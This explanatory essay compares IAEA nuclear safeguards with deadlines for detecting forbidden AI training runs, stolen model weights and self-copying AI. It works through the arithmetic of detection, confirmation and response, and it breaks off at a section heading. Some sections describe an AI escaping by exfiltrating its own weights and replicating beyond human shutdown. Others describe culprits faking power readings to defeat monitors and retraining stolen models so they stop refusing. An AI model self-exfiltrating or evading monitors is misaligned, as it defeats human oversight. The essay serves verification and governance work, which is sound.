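# How quickly forbidden AI training, stolen model weights and self-copying AI would have to be detected

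## Nuclear detection goals and the three AI events compared with them

Nuclear safeguards are the measurements, records and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that countries keep their civil nuclear material out of weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges every member except the five recognised nuclear powers to accept these checks. The agreements quoted in the IAEA Bulletin cover all nuclear material in all peaceful activities under the state's control. Inspectors try to notice missing material before anyone could have turned it into a bomb, and the IAEA has set figures for both the amount and the time.

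According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), writers on the international governance of artificial intelligence (AI) cite this system as a model more often than any other. Borrowing it raises the question of how soon someone would have to notice that a company or government had trained a forbidden AI model, that a thief had stolen a model's weights, or that a model was spreading copies of itself. No official body appears to have set a deadline for detecting any of these. The nuclear deadlines are based on things engineers can weigh and time, so it helps to know where each figure comes from before looking for an AI equivalent.

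### The objective and its figures

The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the objective in the model agreement for treaty members (INFCIRC/153) as "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material". Nearly every word in this phrase is a technical term.

According to the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP, 2022), diversion means using material for a purpose that the agreement prohibits, which in practice means explosives. The IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022) also includes removal "for purposes unknown". It is therefore enough for inspectors to find that material has left the peaceful programme and nobody can account for it, even if they never find a bomb workshop. The glossary uses a separate term, misuse, for making undeclared material in a declared plant,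 for example by secretly putting uranium targets into a reactor and taking out plutonium.

A significant quantity is the approximate amount of material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". It is 8 kg for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction. These amounts allow for losses in manufacture, so they differ from critical masses. In *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, the safeguards analyst George Moore (2025) warns against the common belief that they are the least a bomb needs. The US Department of Energy, which makes different assumptions about the adversary, uses 4 kg for plutonium. Moore estimates that the IAEA would have to inspect about twice as often if it did the same. The IAEA is chronically short of money, so the figure has become a political matter among its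 members, and the inspection budget helps keep the planning convention at 8 kg.

Whether detection is timely depends on the conversion time, which is how long it takes to turn nuclear material into the finished metal components of a bomb. The table lists the IAEA's estimates of this time alongside its timeliness goals, which are the target detection times in the previous, 2001 edition of the glossary (IAEA, 2002).

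| Starting material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal (2001) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg plutonium; 25 kg uranium-235 | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same, as pure compounds such as oxides, or in mixtures and scrap | As above | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same, inside irradiated reactor fuel | As above | 1–3 months | Three months |
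| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

The conversion times assume that the diverter has prepared everything except the nuclear material. They assume that the secret workshops exist, the staff have rehearsed on dummy components made from substitute materials, and the non-nuclear parts of the bomb have been built and tested. The estimates exclude the time needed to transport the material to the workshop and assemble the bomb.

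In the 2001 edition, the IAEA said that detection time should roughly match conversion time. For irradiated fuel and low-enriched uranium, the goals match the longest conversion times in the range. For metal, the one-month goal is three to four times as long as the conversion, a gap that critics of the agency have attacked. The goals also determine how often inspectors check. A one-month goal means checks about once a month, so someone who diverts material the day after an inspector leaves has most of a month before the next check.

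### Slow diversion and the annual accounts

The timeliness goals cover only abrupt diversion, the removal of a significant quantity at once. (A smaller amount can also count as abrupt if it is a large share of what the site holds.) In protracted diversion, small removals add up to a significant quantity within one accounting period. That period is usually a year, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, which adds that in practice the IAEA gives the yearly accounts more weight than the timeliness checks (FDD 2017). The deadline for detecting gradual diversion of plutonium is therefore closer to a year than to a month.

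The yearly check is material accountancy, and it works much like stocktaking in a shop. The operator divides the plant into areas, records everything that enters or leaves each one, and at the end of the period measures what is there. The difference between the books and the stock is the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = (beginning inventory + additions − removals) − ending inventory

Suppose a plant that separates plutonium from used fuel starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, takes in 800 kg and ships out 790 kg. According to its records, 110 kg should be left, but the staff measure 106 kg, so the MUF is 4 kg. For countable items such as fuel assemblies, the MUF should be zero, and any other result has to be investigated. In a plant that handles powders and liquids, nobody expects zero, because scales and chemical analyses have errors and some plutonium sticks in the pipes.

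How large an error is normal? For plutonium reprocessing the IAEA expects a standard deviation of about 1% when an operator closes the books. On 800 kg that comes to 8 kg, exactly one significant quantity, so the missing 4 kg prove nothing. The inspectors must also choose how often they are willing to raise a false alarm. If they accept a 5% chance of one, they react only when the MUF exceeds about 13 kg, and a thief who takes 8 kg over the year then trips the alarm roughly one time in four. If they accept only 1%, the chance of catching the thief falls to about 9%. (These are textbook calculations for a single balance with normally distributed errors. Inspectors also look at trends over several periods, and some large plants draw up balances more often.)

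Inspectors can miss a diversion even when the material is in sealed cans, because they measure only a sample. The agency calculates how many of N items to check as n = N(1 − β^(1/D)), where β is the accepted chance of missing the diversion and D is the number of items a diverter would have to empty to collect a significant quantity. In a store of 200 cans holding 2 kg of plutonium each, a diverter would have to empty four. To have a 90% chance of picking at least one of those four, inspectors must measure 88 cans. A 50% chance requires 32 and a 20% chance requires 11. These three percentages are the agency's usual high, medium and low detection levels. The real chance is lower if the instrument can miss a doctored can. A timeliness goal is therefore incomplete unless it also states a detection probability.

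### Seals, cameras and continuity of knowledge

Measuring plutonium takes time and disrupts the operator's work, so inspectors try to avoid doing it twice. After verifying a container, they close it with a seal that shows whether anyone has opened it, and they may leave a camera recording. Electronic seals run a current or a light signal through a loop and log each opening. Simpler ones carry unique markings that an inspector examines later. As long as the seal is intact and the recording has no gaps, the agency can rely on its earlier measurement. It calls this continuity of knowledge. Some power reactors now run for 18 months between refuellings. At the annual check in a year without refuelling, inspectors leave the fuel in the sealed core and verify it when the core is next opened.

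When a seal breaks or a camera fails, the IAEA can no longer rely on its earlier measurement of the material, so inspectors identify, count and measure the affected items again until they have re-established the inventory. The failure doesn't show that anyone took anything, since seals also break by accident. Remeasuring can be costly. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes cases in which a plant has to shut down a process line during the recount. Where the material is hard to remeasure, as with used fuel in heavy casks, the agency normally applies two containment or surveillance measures from the start, so that one failure does not force a remeasurement.

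Nuclear detection goals depend on the fact that plutonium stays in place unless someone removes it, so an inspector who has lost track of it can weigh it again.

### From one timetable to targets for each state

The 2001 edition defined detection time as the longest time that may pass between a diversion and its detection, which was a requirement for inspectors to meet. The 2022 edition defines it as an estimate of the time available for detecting a step on an acquisition path, the series of steps by which a particular state could obtain a significant quantity in metal form. The term now describes the diverter's route rather than the inspectors' performance. Below, "detection time" keeps its older and more natural sense, the time from a breach until monitoring detects it.

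The 2022 edition drops the goals of one month, three months and one year from its chapter on safeguards concepts, although its entry on inspection frequency still refers to timeliness goals. Conversion times and significant quantities are unchanged. The IAEA replaces the uniform goals with performance targets that it sets for each state, such as a required probability of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity within a given period. Its staff set these targets by mapping the plausible acquisition paths and weighing six factors, including the state's nuclear industry, the quality of its own accounting and how well it cooperates.

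The change goes back to the 1990s, after the discovery of undeclared nuclear material at undeclared sites in countries that had full safeguards agreements. Accurate accounting at the declared plants had not helped to detect it. The agency began to check whether a declaration was complete as well as correct, and to look at the state as a whole. As early as 2001 it allowed longer deadlines for countries where it had found no sign of undeclared activity. NTI's *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism* (2020) listed the transition to state-level safeguards as still incomplete, and where no state-level plan exists the agency relies mainly on its older uniform criteria. The state-level plans are internal documents and their targets are confidential, so the published deadlines that could be copied for AI are those of the older system.

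### Compute, weights and training runs

A current AI model consists mainly of its weights, a very long list of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The weights are a computer file, and anyone with a copy and enough suitable chips can run the model. A developer produces the weights in a training run, a calculation that gradually adjusts the numbers until the model performs well. Training can occupy thousands of chips for weeks or months. "Compute" means the calculation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), and also, loosely, the chips that perform it.

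Three events involving such models invite the comparison with diversion:

- A **forbidden training run** breaks a rule that applies to it, for instance by using more compute than the rule allows or by going ahead without a required licence.
- **Weight theft**, or exfiltration, is the unauthorized copying of weights out of the place where their owner guards them. The culprit may be an outside hacker, an employee or the model itself.
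- **Autonomous replication**, or self-copying, occurs when an AI obtains computers and runs copies of itself on them without human permission.

An AI that escapes would probably exfiltrate its own weights and then replicate. The two events still need separate detection deadlines, because a theft is over once the first complete copy is out, whereas replication can continue as long as computers are available.

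| | Forbidden training run | Weight theft | Self-copying AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverted material | Compute spent on the run | A copy of the weights | Weights, and computers to run them |
| Significant quantity | A compute limit, with none agreed | One usable copy | No counterpart |
| Conversion | The run itself, then final tuning | Loading the file onto chips, perhaps some retraining | Growth from one copy to more than people can shut down |
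| Finished weapon | A model with a dangerous capability, with no agreed test | The same model, running for the thief | No counterpart |

### The forbidden training run

The nuclear scheme fits best here, because chips are physical objects that can be counted. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that governments can rule out secret dangerous development if they account for nearly all AI chips and verify that those chips are being used for something else. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adopts the IAEA's distinction between correct and complete declarations, which separates checking declared compute (whether the reported chips are doing what their owner reported) from finding hidden compute (whether there are other chips). Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looked for equivalents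 of 24 of the agency's tools for compute and model development. The equivalent of the itemised list of nuclear material is a hardware inventory, in which a data centre reports its chips, memory, networking and cooling equipment to a central authority. Krawec rates its feasibility as low for now, because no authority exists that could demand it.

An inventory of chips still doesn't account for the computation done on them. Chips correspond more closely to a reactor or centrifuge than to plutonium. A forbidden training run on declared chips therefore resembles what the IAEA calls misuse more than it resembles diversion, because the chips stay in place but are used for a prohibited purpose.

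Inspectors could instead try to draw up a material balance for the work. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 240,000 chip-hours available each day, and whatever remains after subtracting declared jobs and idle time is unaccounted for. But used chip-hours can't be measured again, so if the log has a gap, recounting the chips won't show what they did during it. Continuity of knowledge therefore matters more here than it does for plutonium, which can be remeasured, unless the operator kept records good enough for somebody to rerun the work and compare the results.

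The closest AI equivalent to a significant quantity comes from a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It judges that training on the scale of 16 H100s (Nvidia data-centre chips) probably poses minimal risk, assuming a realistic length of time. That is an estimate of what is safe to ignore, whereas the 8 kg of plutonium is a planning figure for an amount with which a bomb cannot be ruled out, though less may be enough. There may be a wide gap between an amount of compute that is probably harmless and one that is possibly dangerous.

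Compute is also an awkward unit. It is chips multiplied by time, so 16 chips running for a year deliver as much compute as 10,000 chips running for about 14 hours, if the larger group works with equal efficiency. Protracted and abrupt diversion could therefore supply the same amount. The draft treaty also notes that gathering chips into monitored sites gets harder as the permitted quantity shrinks, the same trade-off Moore describes for plutonium. A compute figure would also become outdated. AMC Insights (2026), a publication from Uppsala University, contrasts the rules on chemical weapons, which have largely held since 1997, with AI capabilities, which change on cycles of 6 to 24 months.

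A plutonium thief has to machine the metal after taking it, and inspectors can detect the theft during this conversion time. In a training run, however, spending the compute is itself the conversion, so a run discovered halfway through has already done half its work. The time available also depends heavily on how the rule defines the breach. If the offence is starting without a licence, inspectors have the whole run to detect it, possibly months. If the offence is passing a compute limit, there may be hardly any conversion time left, because the model is almost as capable an hour before the breach as an hour after it.

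The AI equivalent of a finished weapon is even harder to define. For the IAEA, the finished weapon is an explosive device, which everyone agrees is dangerous. AMC Insights points out that the nerve agent sarin has no civilian use, while the same cluster of chips can train medical models and cyberweapons, so an AI inspector has to judge a capability rather than test for a substance as a chemical inspector does. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* adds that inspectors can count centrifuges without being as capable as the people who built them, but need to be that capable to verify a capability. That may overstate the difficulty, since examiners quite often test people who are better than they are at something. But the nuclear figures are all counted back from an agreed end point, and someone would first have to choose one for AI.

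### Weight theft

Stolen weights resemble diverted plutonium more than compute does in one respect, because the thief acquires a definite thing. A significant quantity is easy to define as one complete copy, or enough of one to work. A thief can take the file in a single transfer or in fragments over weeks, which closely matches the patterns of abrupt and protracted diversion.

Accountancy, however, cannot detect the theft of model weights, because the thief takes a copy and leaves the original in place. Beginning and ending inventory are equal, so the material unaccounted for is zero. The IAEA treats accountancy as its fundamental measure and uses seals and cameras to complement it, but monitors of weights can only watch the exits and the people with access. If they stop watching for even an afternoon, no later inventory check can reveal a theft during that time. Nor can anyone prove that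 stolen weights have been fully recovered. An inspector can weigh 8 kg of returned plutonium to confirm that it is all there, but a thief who returns a disk may have kept another copy.

Conversion is short because most of the hard work is done before the theft. The IAEA's assumption of a fully prepared diverter also applies here. The thief is assumed to have chips waiting and to have practised on a freely downloadable model, the counterpart of the dummy component. The thief then only has to load the file and start it, and perhaps retrain the model so that it stops refusing harmful requests. A stolen model is therefore closer to a machined bomb core than to reactor fuel. The danger depends on which model was stolen, so the end point is as uncertain as it is for the training run.

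### The self-copying AI

The comparison with nuclear safeguards fails in several ways for self-copying AI. Safeguards assume a state with a territory, officials and something to lose. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* describes how the IAEA responds to an anomaly by first asking the state concerned for clarification. When a program is running on rented or hijacked machines in several countries, no government represents it and could be asked to explain.

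The equivalent of the diverted material would be the weights together with the computers that the AI has obtained, and one could conceivably watch for either. But no number of copies is equivalent to the 8 kg threshold for plutonium, because copies can make more copies. The IAEA can fix a threshold because stored plutonium does not multiply, and it can then estimate how long the rest of the work would take. A single copy of an AI might be harmless if its host switches it off within the hour, but might grow into something unmanageable if nobody does.

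Conversion would then mean the growth from a first copy to a population that people can no longer shut down. How long this takes depends on how fast the AI can find computers and pay for them or break into them. If, for illustration, the copies doubled every day, one would become about a thousand in ten days, and noticing three days late would multiply the number of copies to remove by eight. If they doubled every two months, the same delay would hardly matter. The process ends when shutting the AI down stops being practical, rather than with a finished weapon, and that point comes later if defenders are better at finding and disconnecting machines.

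## The case for deadlines set by the time to harm

The strictest way to set a deadline for any of these events is to start from the harm and count backwards. An alarm can prevent harm only if people still have time to act on it, which gives an inequality:

time to detect + time to confirm + time to respond < time from breach to harm

Detection is the time from the breach to the first sign that monitoring picks up. If inspectors visit at intervals, it can take a full interval plus the time they need to analyse what they collected. Confirmation is the time needed to tell a real breach from a faulty sensor or a seal that broke by accident. Response is the time officials then take to decide what to do and carry it out, such as by cutting the power or getting the plutonium returned. The time to harm is the conversion time plus the time the culprit needs for any remaining steps before the result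 is dangerous.

Moving two terms to the other side turns the inequality into a deadline:

time to detect < time from breach to harm − time to confirm − time to respond

If harm would come 30 days after a breach, and confirming the breach and responding take 12 days, monitors have 18 days to detect it. If confirming and responding take 35 days, the deadline is negative, and even instant detection would be too late.

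In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) similarly write that monitors of an AI treaty would ideally detect a violation before the country responsible had gained any meaningful advantage from it.

### Cochran's test of the nuclear goals

Thomas Cochran, a physicist with the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, compared the IAEA's goals with the time to harm in a 2005 paper for the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center. He first checked the agency's conversion time, which assumes that metal can be shaped into bomb parts in 7 to 10 days. He estimated from the dates of uranium shipments in July 1945 that Los Alamos made the last parts of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. So the conversion time was about right, and he found it "puzzling" that the agency gave itself a month for detection.

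If inspectors came every 30 days and a country diverted metal on a random day, they would arrive within the next 10 days about one time in three. The country could avoid even that chance by diverting the metal just after an inspection.

Cochran's second complaint is harder to fix. He thought both the 7 to 10 days and the month were far too short for diplomatic pressure to stop a weapon. They didn't even leave time, he thought, for the IAEA's staff to report to its Board of Governors and for the board to report to the UN Security Council. *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency*, a report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, had similarly warned that the world might detect a violation and still be unable to compel compliance in time to prevent serious consequences. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* also notes the significant delay before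 Security Council sanctions.

The deadline for bomb-ready metal is therefore negative, and more frequent inspections can't fix that. Cochran concluded that countries without nuclear weapons should not be allowed to hold a bomb's worth of the metal, which is an argument for limiting possession rather than setting a detection deadline.

He also objected to the IAEA's figures for other materials. A small shielded laboratory could turn several bombs' worth of plutonium compounds into metal in a few days, so the upper end of the IAEA's range of one to three weeks seemed too long to him. A country with a large reprocessing plant could remove 8 kg of plutonium over about a month and hide the loss within the plant's normal measurement error. A country with a small secret enrichment plant might need only weeks to months to convert low-enriched uranium, while the official goal was a year. He recommended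 setting each detection goal at the lower end of the conversion range. Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), a set of teaching slides, still lists his estimates next to the official goals.

### Is the significant quantity eight times too high?

A deadline also depends on the amount of material that triggers it. In *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed*, Cochran and Paine (1995) argued for cutting the significant quantities about eightfold, from 8 kg to 1 kg for plutonium and from 25 kg to 3 kg for uranium-235.

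Their evidence is mostly historical. The Nagasaki bomb contained 6.1 kg of plutonium and yielded 20 kilotons (equivalent to 20,000 tons of conventional explosive). They calculate that the same design with a 3 kg core would still have yielded about 1 kiloton. In 1951 American designers tested a bomb that also yielded about 1 kiloton, with only 1 to 2 kg of plutonium.

The factor of eight assumes a skilled designer who will settle for a small bomb. In Cochran and Paine's own table, a designer with low technical ability who wants 20 kilotons needs 6 kg of plutonium, not far below the IAEA's 8 kg. They reprint press reports in which other weapons experts take different positions. Richard Garwin, a physicist who had long advised the US government, favoured 4 kg or somewhat less. Carson Mark, a former head of weapon design at Los Alamos, doubted that terrorists could manage with less material and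 called a lower standard a "self-deluding mistake". A twofold cut looks easier to defend than an eightfold one, at least for a first bomb.

Cochran and Paine show how a detection threshold that is too high can delay an alarm by years. In their example, 15 kg of plutonium a year gets stuck in a fuel plant's equipment, and the operator can measure this residue to within 10%. After five years the equipment holds 75 kg, with an uncertainty of 7.5 kg. An inspector with an 8 kg threshold would become seriously concerned only at about that point. With a 1 kg threshold, the inspector would demand a shutdown and clean-out within the first year. Cochran and Paine consider even that too slow, and say the gap between diversion and detection has to be on the order of one to three weeks.

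### Why the IAEA treats its goals as guidelines

The IAEA never promised to satisfy the inequality. Its advisory group of safeguards experts proposed the detection goals in 1977 as provisional guidelines for planning inspections and evaluating the results, not as requirements, and the agency accepted them on those terms. FDD reports that inspectors fully met the timeliness goals for weapons-usable material at 85% of facilities, apparently in 2000.

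Money is a large part of the reason the IAEA has not lowered its benchmarks. After the NRDC published its criticism in 1994, an IAEA spokesman, David Kyd, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the agency had known for some time that its estimates of the material needed for a bomb were too high. But he said that its member states set the benchmarks, and that lower ones could easily double the $68 million it spent each year on inspections. The agency was more guarded in its formal reply, which Cochran and Paine also reprint. It said that repeated reviews of the physics, the availability of weapons technology and the cost had not shown sufficient justification for a change.

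In its reply, the agency also argued, more convincingly, that detection is a continuum, because there is some probability of noticing the diversion of any amount. A country that takes 3 kg can't be sure of getting away with it just because the official threshold is 8 kg. The current IAEA glossary adds that safeguards should deter countries through the risk of early detection, and that this deterrent effect probably grows with the agency's ability to detect, although nobody can really measure it.

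A fair objection to the inequality is that it leaves out deterrence. A late alarm can still prevent a breach if the potential culprit expects it and fears the punishment. But this deterrent effect depends on whether anyone can still punish the culprit afterwards. A company that finishes a forbidden model has offices and bank accounts, so a court can fine it a month later. A government may be much harder to punish once it has finished a bomb, or an AI model of comparable military value, than it was the month before.

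### How long a forbidden training run takes

For a training run, simple arithmetic gives a first estimate of the time to harm:

training time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × share of that speed achieved)

The last term accounts for the time chips spend waiting for data and for each other. Nvidia's H100 is rated at roughly 10^15 operations per second for 16-bit arithmetic. If each chip achieves 40% of that, 100,000 chips perform 4 × 10^19 operations per second, and a run of 10^26 FLOP takes 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days.

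The table repeats the calculation for the B200, a newer Nvidia chip. It is about 2.25 times as fast as the first chip in 16-bit arithmetic and about 4.5 times as fast if the developer uses less precise 8-bit numbers.

| Number of chips | 10^15 FLOP per second | B200, 16-bit | B200, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 29 days | 13 days | 6 days |
| 10,000 | 289 days | 129 days | 64 days |
| 1,000 | 7.9 years | 3.5 years | 1.8 years |

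Real runs won't follow these figures exactly. Very large groups of chips tend to waste a larger share of their speed, and the developer still has to tune the model after the main run. But developers save copies of the model during training, and somebody could start using one before the run ends.

The slowest runs in the table are probably no threat. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, assumes a developer has at most two years to train any one model. In that time, 1,000 of the older chips could not finish a 10^26 run, but 1,000 B200s using 8-bit numbers just could.

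In uranium enrichment, the capacity that makes a legal business efficient also shortens the warning time. According to a report from the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory (PPPL), a plant large enough to fuel about 30 reactors could, under highly idealised conditions, turn its stock of low-enriched uranium into about nine significant quantities of weapons-grade uranium a day. A plant with an eighth of that capacity would make about ten in nine days.

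### From a daily chance of detection to a deadline

Monitoring rarely works like an inspection on a fixed date. More often there is some chance each day that an analyst spots an odd pattern in the power use, or that an employee talks. If that chance is p, and there are n days on which an alarm would still be early enough, the chance of catching the run in time is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If the run takes 29 days, and confirming the alarm and stopping the run take 10 days together, monitors have 19 days to detect it. With a 5% chance of detection each day, they have a 38% chance (0.95^19) of missing it on all 19 days, and so a 62% chance of catching it in time. To raise that to 90%, they would need a daily chance of about 11%.

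The next table applies the same 10 days to other versions of the 10^26 run.

| Run | Days left for detection | Caught in time at 5% a day | Daily chance needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 chips at 10^15 | 279 | Almost always | 0.8% |
| 100,000 chips at 10^15 | 19 | 62% | 11% |
| 100,000 B200s, 16-bit | 3 | 14% | 54% |
| 100,000 B200s, 8-bit | None | Never | Impossible |

The same monitoring system is nearly perfect in the first row and useless in the last, although the rule and the compute are identical. A single deadline for "a 10^26 run" would therefore mean little unless it also specified the largest number and fastest type of chips the culprit might use.

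Responding faster helps as much as detecting faster. For the 16-bit B200 run, cutting the response time from 10 days to 5 leaves eight days for detection instead of three. With a 5% chance of detection each day, the chance of catching the run in time rises from 14% to 34%. Governments may not be able to count on such a system soon. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a survey of possible treaties by Harack, Trager and colleagues, rates agreements on detecting and responding to computational emergencies as not verifiable today and "maybe" verifiable after five years of serious effort.

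The formula is also optimistic because it assumes that each day gives monitors a new, independent chance to catch the culprit. In practice, someone who can fake the power readings on the first day can probably still fake them on the nineteenth. If half of all culprits could defeat the system completely, monitors would never catch more than half, however long the run lasted. Using several unrelated detection methods would bring the real chance of detection closer to the formula's result.

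Stolen weights need so little work before they can cause harm that the theft may have to be detected before the copy is complete. A self-copying AI has no fixed run length to put into the formula.

### Which amount of compute should start the clock?

Every calculation so far has used a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but laws and proposals set different thresholds, which in practice serve as significant quantities. The table gives the thresholds that Rahman lists and the monitoring threshold from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It also shows how long 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 FLOP per second and running at 40% utilization, would take to reach each one.

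| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | What happens above it | Time on 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Developer must be open about risks and report incidents | 289 days |
| US Executive Order 14110 (October 2023 to January 2025) | 10^26 | Developer had to report the run to the government | 289 days |
| The same order, for models trained mainly on biological sequences | 10^23 | As above | 7 hours |
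| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Developer must evaluate the model's safety | 29 days |
| Draft treaty | 10^24 | Ban | 3 days |
| Draft treaty, for further training of an existing model | 10^23 | Ban | 7 hours |
| Draft treaty | 10^22 | Approval and monitoring | 42 minutes |

Only the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) bans training runs because of their size. Under the other rules, a developer may exceed the size threshold if it does the paperwork and the tests, so the breach would be an undeclared or untested run.

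Rahman quotes estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train and GPT-5 about 6.6 × 10^25. Both are above the European threshold and below the Californian one. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took 3.3 × 10^24 and crosses only the treaty's thresholds. California's reporting threshold is 100 times the treaty's threshold for a ban, although the two serve different purposes. By comparison, the IAEA and its critics differ by a factor of eight over what amount of plutonium matters.

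MIRI's reason for choosing such a low figure is that nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous capability, and that setting the limit too high could be disastrous. Its agreement would also let parties keep up to 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside monitored sites. At the rates used above, 16 chips need 18 days for 10^22 FLOP and about five years for 10^24. The two limits fit together fairly well, then, unless somebody links many such small groups of chips. (Rahman, who also works at MIRI, proposes changing the treaty's registration rules for exactly that reason.)

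A compute threshold gives warning time only if it is set below the amount that is actually dangerous. Suppose that detection, confirmation and response together take 20 days. In that time, 100,000 chips running at a combined 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second add about 7 × 10^25 FLOP. If the danger began at 10^26 FLOP and crossing the threshold counted as the breach, the threshold would have to be about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. For 10,000 chips, it could be as high as 9.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

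*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that better algorithms steadily increase what a small amount of compute can do, which also shortens the time to harm. If, for illustration, the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, a 29-day run would take about 14 days after one year and 7 after two on the same chips.

### Smaller runs on top of an existing model

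The short times in the last column matter most when the culprit starts from an existing model. Developers now improve finished models with further training, which builds on the compute already spent. Rahman puts the training of Llama 3.1-405B, whose weights anyone can download, at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Another 10^23 FLOP would add less than 0.3%. A hundred of the older chips could do that much training in 29 days, and 10,000 could do it in about seven hours.

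Uranium is a close parallel. In Cochran's tables, a country that starts with fresh reactor fuel instead of natural uranium, and has enough to waste some, needs over 80% less enrichment work to make enough for a bomb. The IAEA accounts for this by giving each material its own conversion time. An AI rule that counts only the FLOP of the latest run doesn't account for the training the starting model has already had. The draft treaty does, crudely, by setting the limit for further training at a tenth of the limit for new models.

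It is unclear whether the smaller runs are the greater danger. MIRI's *Summary* of the treaty says that large training runs are not the only source of rapid gains in capability, and Rahman writes that a developer who already has a large model can improve its reasoning and coding relatively easily. Neither measures how much danger a run of 10^23 FLOP adds to a given model, and the amount surely varies with the model and the training data. But if even a few such runs are dangerous, the inequality allows only seven hours for them, which is hardly enough time to reach the right officials, let alone confirm a breach and stop it.

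A monitor could meet every deadline for large runs even if large runs were the wrong thing to monitor. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* similarly notes that proving a developer stayed under a limit on operations doesn't show that the limit was the right one. Its proposals cover work that occupies thousands of chips for several months, which is also the kind of work for which the inequality leaves the most time.

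## The case for limits that leave years of warning

Cochran's remedy for bomb-ready metal was to keep countries from holding it. Rule-makers can apply the same idea more widely. Instead of speeding up detection, they can restrict what each party holds to lengthen the breakout time, which is how long a party would need to reach a dangerous capability if it started from the most the rules allow. With strict enough limits, even slow inspectors would notice a breach in time.

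### The year that the Iran deal bought

In 2015 Iran agreed with six world powers to restrict its uranium enrichment. Iran's breakout time was the time it would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, not including the time to build the bomb. Before the deal, American officials estimated it at two to three months, and they wanted it to be at least a year.

They got it by limiting both Iran's centrifuges and its stockpile of enriched uranium. Iran could enrich uranium with only 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type and keep only 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride (the gas that centrifuges process), enriched to no more than 3.67% uranium-235. Iran put about 13,000 surplus centrifuges into storage under IAEA monitoring and shipped some 11 tonnes of low-enriched material to Russia.

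A rough calculation shows why the deal needed both limits. Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units (SWU). An old Iranian centrifuge delivers about 0.9 SWU a year, so 5,060 of them deliver about 4,550 SWU a year.

| Starting material | Work for one bomb's worth | Time on 5,060 centrifuges |
|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium only | 5,400 SWU | 14 months |
| Natural uranium plus the permitted 300 kg | 4,400 SWU | 12 months |
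| Plenty of 3.67% uranium | 1,500 SWU | 4 months |
| Uranium already at 60% | 60 SWU | 5 days |

Without the stockpile limit, the same centrifuges could have produced a bomb's worth of uranium in about four months, and twice as many could have done it in two. These times come from the standard formula for ideal enrichment to 90% and leave out any delay in rearranging the centrifuges.

The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018. Iran began to exceed the deal's limits in July 2019 and started enriching uranium to 60% in April 2021. In February 2023 Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, told Congress that Iran would need about 12 days to make enough material for one bomb. Iran announced most of the steps itself, so slow detection contributed little to this outcome. Other governments had the warning time the deal was meant to give them, and used much of it for talks that failed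 to restore the limits.

### A breakout time for AI

A proposal published in September 2026, shortly before a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, would apply this design to a pause in AI development. It would set the limits so that a skilled and well-funded team needed two to three years to get from the permitted models to gravely dangerous ones, meaning models that can improve themselves without human researchers or that enable attacks with biological weapons.

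The target is this long because nobody can estimate breakout time well. If an estimate of three years is three times too long, governments still have a year to react, whereas the same error in a one-year estimate leaves them four months. The author admits that the one-year minimum is somewhat arbitrary, but slow institutions need about that long.

As in the Iran deal, two limits work together, here on models and chips, and negotiators could loosen one by tightening the other. A pause that allowed OpenAI's GPT-6 and a certain number of chips might leave about as much time as one that allowed only Anthropic's Fable 5.0 and twice as many chips. The author's gut instinct is that governments should destroy at least the weights of GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1.

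Destroying weights can only push everyone back to the best models people have already downloaded, which the author places six to eight months behind the leaders. The author guesses that self-improving AI is one to two years away at the current pace, so reaching it from the downloaded models would take 18 to 32 months. That range only partly overlaps the target of two to three years, so limits on chips would have to provide the remaining time.

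According to the proposal, limits should be set well short of the danger line because AI progress speeds up as each new model helps researchers build the next. If getting from 60% to 80% of the way to a dangerous model takes 12 months, and getting from 80% to 100% takes six, a cap at 60% leaves 18 months of warning. Raising the cap to 80%, half the remaining distance, cuts the warning by two-thirds, to six months.

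The author's contrast between uranium and AI holds for quantity, since each kilogram of uranium takes the same work as the one before, but not for purity. By the time uranium reaches 60% purity, about 99% of the work of reaching 90% is done. The Iran deal capped purity as well as quantity, and an AI agreement would have the same reason to cap capability as well as chips.

### How MIRI's draft slows a secret run

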